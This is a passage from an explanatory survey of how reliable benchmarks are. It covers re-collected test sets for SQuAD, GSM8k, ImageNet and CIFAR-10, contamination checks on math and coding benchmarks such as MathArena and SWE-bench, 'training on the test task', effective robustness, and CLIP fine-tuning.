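Miller and colleagues find no evidence of adaptive overfitting in the Wikipedia results. The slope of 0.92 means that better models lost slightly more, which could be a sign of overfitting. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker one lost only 0.7 points. But human readers, whom nobody had selected by their scores on the old questions, lost almost as much as XLNet, falling from 95.1 to 92.4. Slightly harder questions or less consistent reference answers would explain both losses.

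The study also includes an accidental test for contamination. SQuAD has a public development set and a hidden test set, and nearly all models scored about the same on both. Three models scored noticeably higher on the public set, which their developers had used to train them.

The ranking changed little on the new Wikipedia questions. XLNet stayed first, BERT-Large went from eighth to ninth, and a model called Jenga fell from 62nd to 71st. Scores fell much more on the Reddit and Amazon questions. The change of source must be the main reason, since the same procedure lowered scores so little with Wikipedia passages. Miller and colleagues could not say what makes the Reddit and Amazon passages hard. Differences in answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained only a small part of the drop.

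### A second set of school arithmetic problems

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%, and many people suspected that the problems had leaked into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a new set, GSM1k, modelled on the ImageNet replication. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data.

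Paid writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any with conflicting answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then cut these to 1,205 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with bigger numbers. It initially kept the problems private.

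Three checks suggest that the difficulty matched:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones.
- Two models trained before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

The last check is weak because such old models can solve hardly any of the problems. GPT-2 XL solved less than 1% of either set. The human results are better evidence and suggest that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

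Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8k's training set, and the alternative used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. The models below date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points | Change with the alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
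| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k version) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

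For a model with about 50% accuracy, the gap has a standard error of about two points, so a three-point drop can easily be due to chance. The gap also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved 18.7% of GSM8k with the standard prompt and 76.0% with an alternative prompt, probably because the automatic grader could not read many of its answers to the standard prompt. It scored 3.1 points higher on the new problems than on GSM8k with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the alternative.

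Patterns across whole families of models are therefore more convincing than single results. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same tendency less strongly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or no accuracy.

GSM8k still separated strong models from weak ones, but small differences in score could be misleading. Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on the old problems and 7 points behind on the new ones. Even models whose accuracy fell sharply could solve arithmetic problems they had never seen. Math-Shepherd, for example, solved three quarters of the new problems.

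### Does the gap come from memorised text?

To test whether contamination caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and this probability tends to be higher for text from its training data. They used the average log-probability per character so that long and short problems would count equally.

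Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k text also tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This relationship is modest and accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranks (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

Some models do not fit this pattern. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but their accuracy barely fell on the new questions. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a relatively low probability and had one of the largest gaps. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader leaked information about GSM8k's solutions. They also mention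 developers who collect training data similar to the benchmark, and those who overfit adaptively in the usual sense, by choosing a model's final version based on its benchmark score.

Another way to look for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it can write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines how often this raises a false alarm. It gave seven small open models the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the test flagged 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Short endings are easier to guess, so many of the flags may be weak evidence of memorization.

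As a control, the study used 60 problems from competitions held after that model's release. A measure of similar wording still flagged four of them (6.7%). Requiring an exact match removed these false alarms, and by that standard the model completed 8.8% of MATH-500. This is reasonable evidence that the model had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how many points they added to its score.

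### Training on the test task

New questions in the old format won't reveal every unfair advantage. If one developer has trained a model on a hundred thousand arithmetic word problems and another has not, the first model will do better on both GSM8k and GSM1k. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task", which they don't regard as cheating. The term includes adding questions and answers to the training data, and choosing training data by how much it improves benchmark scores.

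They compared 56 openly available models on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All were base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. Larger models trained on more text usually score higher, so the comparison had to allow for the amount of computation used in training. The researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

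Here r is the score from random guessing, C is training computation, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. Beyond c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones trained with the same computation.

The newer models led the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining lead was small and no longer statistically significant.

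This could mean that newer models had already had such practice. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. When they gave both the copies and the originals the full practice, the lead disappeared again.

A further experiment helps to separate practice from memorised answers. ARC and HellaSwag, like MMLU, have four possible answers per question, but in their standard form the model never sees the options as a list. The evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead in this form. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, and asked for a letter, the newer models were far ahead. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so the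 lead probably came from skill with lettered questions. The newer models' lead on MMLU also vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options.

Giving all the language models the same task-specific training changed their rankings much more than new photographs had changed the rankings of image classifiers. On average, a model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8k and 4.8 on MMLU, and the largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. ImageNet classifiers had mostly received the same task-specific training before they were compared.

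Whether the adjusted score is better than the ordinary one depends on its use. The ordinary score is the right guide for someone who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions today, because they benefit from the practice the model has had. But it can mislead someone choosing a base model to fine-tune, who needs to know how well the model will do after fine-tuning. The adjustment also takes extra computation and requires suitable practice data, which doesn't exist for many subjects.

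The choice of practice data can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example by trial and error. The model then answers each benchmark question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, without using the correct answers. When they trained models this way on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

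They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions were on average 27 points more accurate than the base model. The difference nearly vanished after all the models received the same treatment. Only a version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept its lead.

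Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from greater familiarity with the task. But their treatment is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that several of the fine-tuned versions had received, so the base model may have caught up by learning the same things. The result shows that the base model could reach that level with very little outside help, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuning taught nothing.

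### New competition problems every year

Mathematics competitions supply new questions that benchmark makers don't have to write. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models within hours or days of a competition, before developers have had time to train on the problems. One source is the AIME, a yearly American school competition with 30 problems whose answers are numbers.

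They compared scores on the AIME of 2024, which had been online for a year, with scores on the 2025 edition. To allow for a difference in difficulty, they used the results of human participants. If the top 1% of students scored 84% one year and 78% the next, a model that matched them in the first year should also score about 78% in the second. (These two figures are only an example.)

Many models did better on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, often by 10 to 20 points and, for Alibaba's QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a harder but less famous competition whose problems are less likely to appear in training data.

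With only 30 problems a year, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points. Testing more models doesn't fully solve this, because they all answer the same 60 problems, and the 2024 set may have suited language models better than it suited students. QwQ's result is stronger evidence of contamination, since other models had much smaller gaps on the same two sets. The contrast with HMMT also supports that explanation.

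Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and one HMMT problem, had similar versions already online. Most were among the easier problems and hardly affected the results. Model rankings were fairly stable across the 2025 editions of AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, with rank correlations above 0.8. That comparison involves only new problems, so it doesn't show whether contamination had distorted the 2024 ranking.

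*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training. The paper attributes the drop mainly to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems but was correct whenever it did finish. However, the model finished only 11 of the 30 problems from 2025, and remembering an old problem might also help a model finish, so the pattern doesn't rule out contamination.

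Results on written proofs are also mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares how models do on competition problems from before and after their training data ends. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All three models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but for some other competitions the difference was mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varies from year to year.

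For general knowledge, rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy fell on reworded questions while the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Models did worse than expected more often on older benchmarks, which would be consistent with contamination. Rewording is a weaker test than writing new questions because the facts and answers stay the same, so a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question.

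New mathematics problems also stop being useful quickly. By May 2026 the MathArena team had retired all but one of its original benchmarks because models solved nearly everything in them, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, weeks after the students had taken it, so contamination can't account for much of that score. Models' average score across the team's benchmarks had risen from 45% to 84% within a year, so the gaps on the 2024 AIME are weak evidence of what models can do now.

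### Two coding benchmarks and their retirement

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experienced programmers had checked 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones.

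OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the problems were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description did not ask for.

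That share is 82 of the 500 problems. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, so the slowdown near 81% may have had little to do with the models' limits.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

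The two faults make each other worse. A model that has to guess the name of a function will usually fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from a later version of the software. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added overall, and we can't work it out from these examples alone.

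OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which researchers at Scale AI had built from 1,865 longer tasks. According to the software company Tessl, some of these come from private and commercial code that models are less likely to have seen. The tasks were also meant to be harder, so a model's scores on the two benchmarks would differ even if it had never seen any of the Verified tasks. Scores on Pro were much lower at first. An anonymous blog post, Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, reports 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro for Claude Opus 4.5. It concludes that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage, but that doesn't follow when the tasks differ in difficulty. A fair test would need new tasks of the same length and difficulty as the old ones, as in GSM1k.

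The replacement did not stay useful for long either. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of these tasks to be broken, and experienced programmers judged 34.1% to be broken. If the broken tasks were all impossible to pass, no model could score much above about 70%, so the best models must have passed some of them. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the description left out.

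OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now asks for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing models, because the descriptions and tests in public projects were written for people who could ask each other for clarification.

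## Do re-tuning, new training data or better models recover the lost accuracy?

Recht and colleagues adjusted the training settings of CIFAR-10 classifiers and added some of the new images to the training set, but recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Later studies of hundreds of models found that better models score higher on the new images, but mostly by the amount expected from their scores on the old images.

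### Retraining on CIFAR-10

The experiments used a VGG network that scored 93.6% on the old test images and about 85% on the new ones. If its designers had chosen training settings that happened to suit the old images, other settings should do better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues ran a grid search over seven learning rates, five amounts of dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and five of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best of these 175 combinations raised accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%, a gain of ten images out of 2,000. Because the researchers compared the combinations on those same images, the gain may be due to chance.

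Badly chosen settings are therefore unlikely to have caused this network's loss of accuracy. However, the search did not vary the network's design, which researchers had also developed while testing on the old images.

Recht and colleagues next moved about 1,000 of the new images into the training set, retrained the network and tested it on the rest. Two random splits gave accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They conclude that either the new images do not differ much from the old ones, or the network cannot learn the difference.

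The 1,000 new images may also have been too few. They made up only 2% of the enlarged training set, so the network still learned almost entirely from the old collection. With about 1,000 images left for testing, each result has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, which could hide a modest improvement. The experiment makes it unlikely that a small number of new examples would recover most of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't show what 50,000 would do.

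In the third experiment, Recht and colleagues used cross-validation, as in their ImageNet check. They held out each fifth of the training images in turn and trained on the other four fifths plus the old test images.

| Model | Old test images | Range over the five held-out groups | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.6% | 93.5% to 94.0% | 84.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7% | 96.0% to 96.5% | 89.7% |
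| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2% to 97.4% | 93.0% |

Cross-validation did not predict the accuracy losses of four to nine points because all five folds came from the 2009 collection. No way of splitting that collection can show how accurate a model will be on a different one.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Switching to a better model does raise accuracy on the new images, because the models lie close to a rising line. It is harder to say whether a given change makes a model cope better with the shift or merely makes it better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure for this. Let β(x) be the accuracy on the shifted data that an ordinary model with accuracy x on the old test set would have. Then

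effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on the old test set)

For ImageNetV2 we can use the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2. The models in this table are invented.

| Model | Old images | Line predicts | New images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0 |
| Newer network | 82.0% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 0 |
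| Ordinary network after treatment A | 66.0% | 53.1% | 56.0% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary network after treatment B | 76.5% | 64.7% | 67.0% | +2.3 |

The newer network is the best choice for classifying the new photographs, but it has no effective robustness, because its score is exactly what the line predicts. Treatment A gives the highest effective robustness but makes the network less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on the shifted data after treatment. This is −8.2 points for A and +2.8 for B, so only B is worth using.

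### What lifted models above the line

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most conditions were artificial, such as added blur or fog, but seven used unmodified pictures. These included ImageNetV2, video frames and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in varied scenes. They fitted a baseline curve to 78 models with ordinary training. Another 86 models had special treatment meant to make them robust, such as training on images altered to fool them (adversarial training) or on distorted copies of the training images (data augmentation).

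These treatments gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of it. Across the models without standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Recht and colleagues had already found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model fell almost exactly on their line.

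Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet's 1.2 million images. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the prediction, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, and EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million Google images, was 1.1 points above it. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was 0.2 points below the prediction, so the quantity of data can't fully explain the exceptions.

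These gains are small compared with the loss. The line predicted that EfficientNet-L2 would lose 8.6 points, and it lost 7.5. PNASNet, the best model on the old images in the 2019 comparison, had lost 10.7. About a third of the improvement from 10.7 to 7.5 came from effective robustness, and the rest came from EfficientNet-L2's higher accuracy.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of quantity separately by training models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with fewer categories. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness did not change. They suggest that the variety or labelling of the larger collections may matter more than their size, or that extra data helps only once a model is already very accurate.

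Some treatments worked well on other kinds of shift. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a combination of two augmentation methods gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models, which means they were less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 models trained normally.

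Better models can also recover lost accuracy quickly when the test images were chosen because one particular model got them wrong. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. For models better than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The ImageNetV2 images were not selected for model errors, and progress on them has been much slower.

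Taori and colleagues assumed that a perfect classifier would score about the same on the original ImageNet test set and ImageNetV2, because people had checked the labels. But both sets contain wrong labels, and these seem to lower models' accuracy more on ImageNetV2. Part of the remaining gap may therefore persist even if models get better at recognising objects.

### How often the line appears

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether such lines appear only with re-collected test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and used the probit scale to compare each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

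| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to the re-collected images of Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

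They also varied the hyperparameters, stopped training early, and trained on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. These changes all moved models along the line but not above it. The failed grid search fits this pattern. Better settings can raise accuracy on the new images, but the VGG network already had settings that worked well on the old ones, so there was little left to gain.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. Suppose the images of two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier measures each image along some direction θ of length one and answers according to the sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit score is

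z₁ = θ·μ / σ

In the shifted data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one and β is now just a number, and the spread becomes γσ. The new probit score is

z₂ = (α/γ) × z₁ + β/(γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term puts every classifier on one line with slope α/γ. The second term could scatter them around that line, but two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The scatter is therefore small unless the shift is very large.

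This argument assumes that θ is unrelated to Δ. A model that has also trained on other data may have learned something about the direction of the shift, and can then score above the line. More examples from the old distribution don't provide this information. This agrees with what Taori and colleagues found, although real images are not distributed in round clouds and most of the models are not linear.

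### Where the line breaks

One medical dataset tests how well models detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A model's accuracy at the familiar hospitals was therefore a very poor guide to its accuracy at the new one.

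Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakens the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original images and on the altered ones, with an R² of 0.44. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it changes the shape of the data's distribution, which the theory assumes stays the same. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same shape as the variation in the images, R² rose to 0.93.

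ImageNet models that were never trained on CIFAR-10 are another exception, and they may help explain the drop on CIFAR-10. They can classify its pictures because all ten CIFAR-10 classes have counterparts in ImageNet. Miller and colleagues found that these models still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, but lost less accuracy than the usual line would predict. Models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were back on the line. The researchers infer that part of the ordinary drop comes from training on CIFAR-10, and that the new images are also somewhat harder for current models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on CIFAR-10, since an ImageNet model also gets no benefit from CIFAR-10's near-duplicates or from years of tuning on its test set.

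*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong labels, combined with nuisance features, can even make accuracy on familiar and shifted data negatively correlated. Nuisance features are details of an image that have no bearing on the right answer. A model that fits wrong labels has to rely on such details, which may do little harm until the data change. For linear classifiers, the paper proves conditions under which the resulting error must be large. ImageNet's training labels contain mistakes too, yet its models stay close to the line on ImageNetV2, so wrong labels alone are evidently not enough to reverse the relation.

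### Does progress on ImageNet help with other tasks?

Few people need to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so it matters more whether better ImageNet models are better at other tasks. Testing this differs from testing on ImageNetV2 because developers first train the model on examples of the new task.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 other image collections, including food, birds, cars and textures. When they kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other tasks was 0.99. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it was 0.96. When they trained the same designs from random weights, it was 0.55 overall, 0.86 for the larger collections and 0.29 for those with fewer than 10,000 examples.

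The correlation of 0.99 appeared only when all the networks were trained on ImageNet in the same way. With the versions that developers had published, the correlation was low and not statistically significant, because of a few training tricks such as dropout and label smoothing (telling the network to be slightly less certain of each label). These tricks changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. But when the networks' weights were kept fixed, they worsened results on other tasks by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. A small gain on ImageNet can therefore come with a real loss on other tasks, even if the gain would hold up on new ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the damage.

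All 12 collections came from the web, as ImageNet did. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) instead used six datasets that scientists, doctors or companies had gathered for a practical purpose, and fine-tuned 19 models on each with extensive tuning. From AlexNet, at 57% on ImageNet, to a ConvNeXt, at 83%, models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on these datasets, but most of the gain came at the lower end of that range. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the fitted lines give the following benefits, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

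| Task | Gain from 10 more points on ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Protein patterns in cells | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

For eye disease, changes specific to the task still raised scores after better ImageNet designs had stopped helping, so the models had not yet reached the best possible score. Stronger colour changes and distortions of the training images added about 3 points on the 100-point scale. With larger images and extra data as well, the old ResNet-50 reached 89.6, slightly ahead of the deeper ResNet-152 at 89.0. The winner of the original competition had reached 93.6.

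Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *ImageNot*, where they asked whether researchers would have made the same progress with a different benchmark. They built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 other categories and 1,000 pictures of each. They took the pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and used a program to match captions to categories. Nobody checked the labels. A network could distinguish ImageNot pictures from ImageNet ones 97% of the time.

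Nine well-known designs, trained on ImageNot from random weights, ranked exactly as they did on ImageNet. Each had the same tuning budget, so the researchers could not keep adjusting until the expected order appeared. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for EfficientNet V2, against 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But EfficientNet V2's relative improvement over AlexNet was almost identical, since 60/40 is 1.50 and 85/57 is 1.49. Across all nine designs, accuracies relative to AlexNet on the two datasets have a correlation of 0.99, and a line fitted to them has a slope of 1.01.

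This is strong evidence that the main advances in network design also work on pictures outside ImageNet. But it covers only nine famous designs, not the many small refinements in between, and it concerns designs rather than trained models. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet's categories from LAION captions, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the rebuilt version. They argue that ImageNet's makers favoured stereotypical views of each object because they looked at the pictures before choosing them.

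The findings of Fang and colleagues and of Salaudeen and Hardt are compatible. ImageNot has a million varied web pictures for training, while the practical tasks had about 3,000 to 46,000 training images, many unlike ordinary photographs. The results also depend on the range of models compared. Accuracy improves on almost every task from AlexNet to the best networks, but differences among networks that are already good predict much less about accuracy on specialised tasks.

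### Current vision models

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) repeated the comparison with 46 models, many of them trained on enormous collections of pictures and text. Its nine ecology tasks include identifying fungi, plankton and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average score on these tasks. The rank correlation was 0.55 across all the models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. Some decline is normal when comparing only models with similar scores, and the 0.42 has a wide margin of error, from 0.15 to 0.65.

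Stevens estimates that when two of the stronger models are compared, the one with the higher ImageNet score is the worse choice for ecology about 30% of the time. This estimate uses a formula meant for a different kind of rank correlation, so the true share is probably a little higher. Training data clearly mattered. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, scored 80.0% on ImageNet and averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks, while AIMv2, a general model, scored 86.7% and averaged 36.9. Still, the best general model on ImageNet, SigLIP 2, also had the best ecology average, 43.5. Stevens kept all the models' weights fixed, so fine-tuning might change the order.

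Higher accuracy also does not guarantee that a model can recognise when a picture belongs to none of the known categories. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 ImageNet models on this. Up to the 76% accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, more accurate models tended to do better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, accuracy was almost unrelated to this ability (−0.08).

Current models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when ImageNet photographs are cropped. Volkov and colleagues cut out every object their annotators had marked and tested all or most of ten recent models on the crops. EVA-02, the most accurate on whole photographs, fell from 91.4% to 58.0% on these tight crops, while SigLIP2-g fell only from 89.0% to 71.4%. Gemma 4, a general model for text and images, was 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole photographs but about two points ahead on the tight crops. EVA-02 was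 trained on whole ImageNet photographs, and many of the crops show small objects without their surroundings. On wider crops that still contained only one marked object, its accuracy rose to 77.8%, about a point behind SigLIP2-g.

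## What does fine-tuning on one dataset do to accuracy on others?

EVA-02's losses on cropped objects suggest that training on ImageNet photographs can make a model worse at recognising other pictures. To test this, researchers need a model that can sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without having trained on ImageNet, so that they can compare its accuracy before and after that training.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is such a model. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on pictures and captions from the web to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each category, and picks the closest match.

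### CLIP before and after ImageNet

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, kept CLIP's image network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which they equate to about three years of progress. Average accuracy on seven shifted datasets fell slightly, though accuracy hardly changed on the two made of video frames. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list the results for the other five.

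| Test set | CLIP without ImageNet training | With a classifier trained on ImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

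Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, so much of the gain carried over to new photographs collected in nearly the same way. The gain did not extend to pictures that look different from ImageNet's.

CLIP's image network had not changed, so it still produced the same numbers for a sculpture or a sketch. The loss of accuracy must come from the new classifier, which used those numbers in a way that worked better for ImageNet photographs but worse for sculptures. The classifier may have relied on accidental patterns in ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues say they cannot confidently explain the loss.

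They also trained classifiers on one to 128 ImageNet images per category. CLIP's advantage over ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy shrank as the number of training images increased, and it was almost gone with the full training set.

### Robustness rises and falls during fine-tuning

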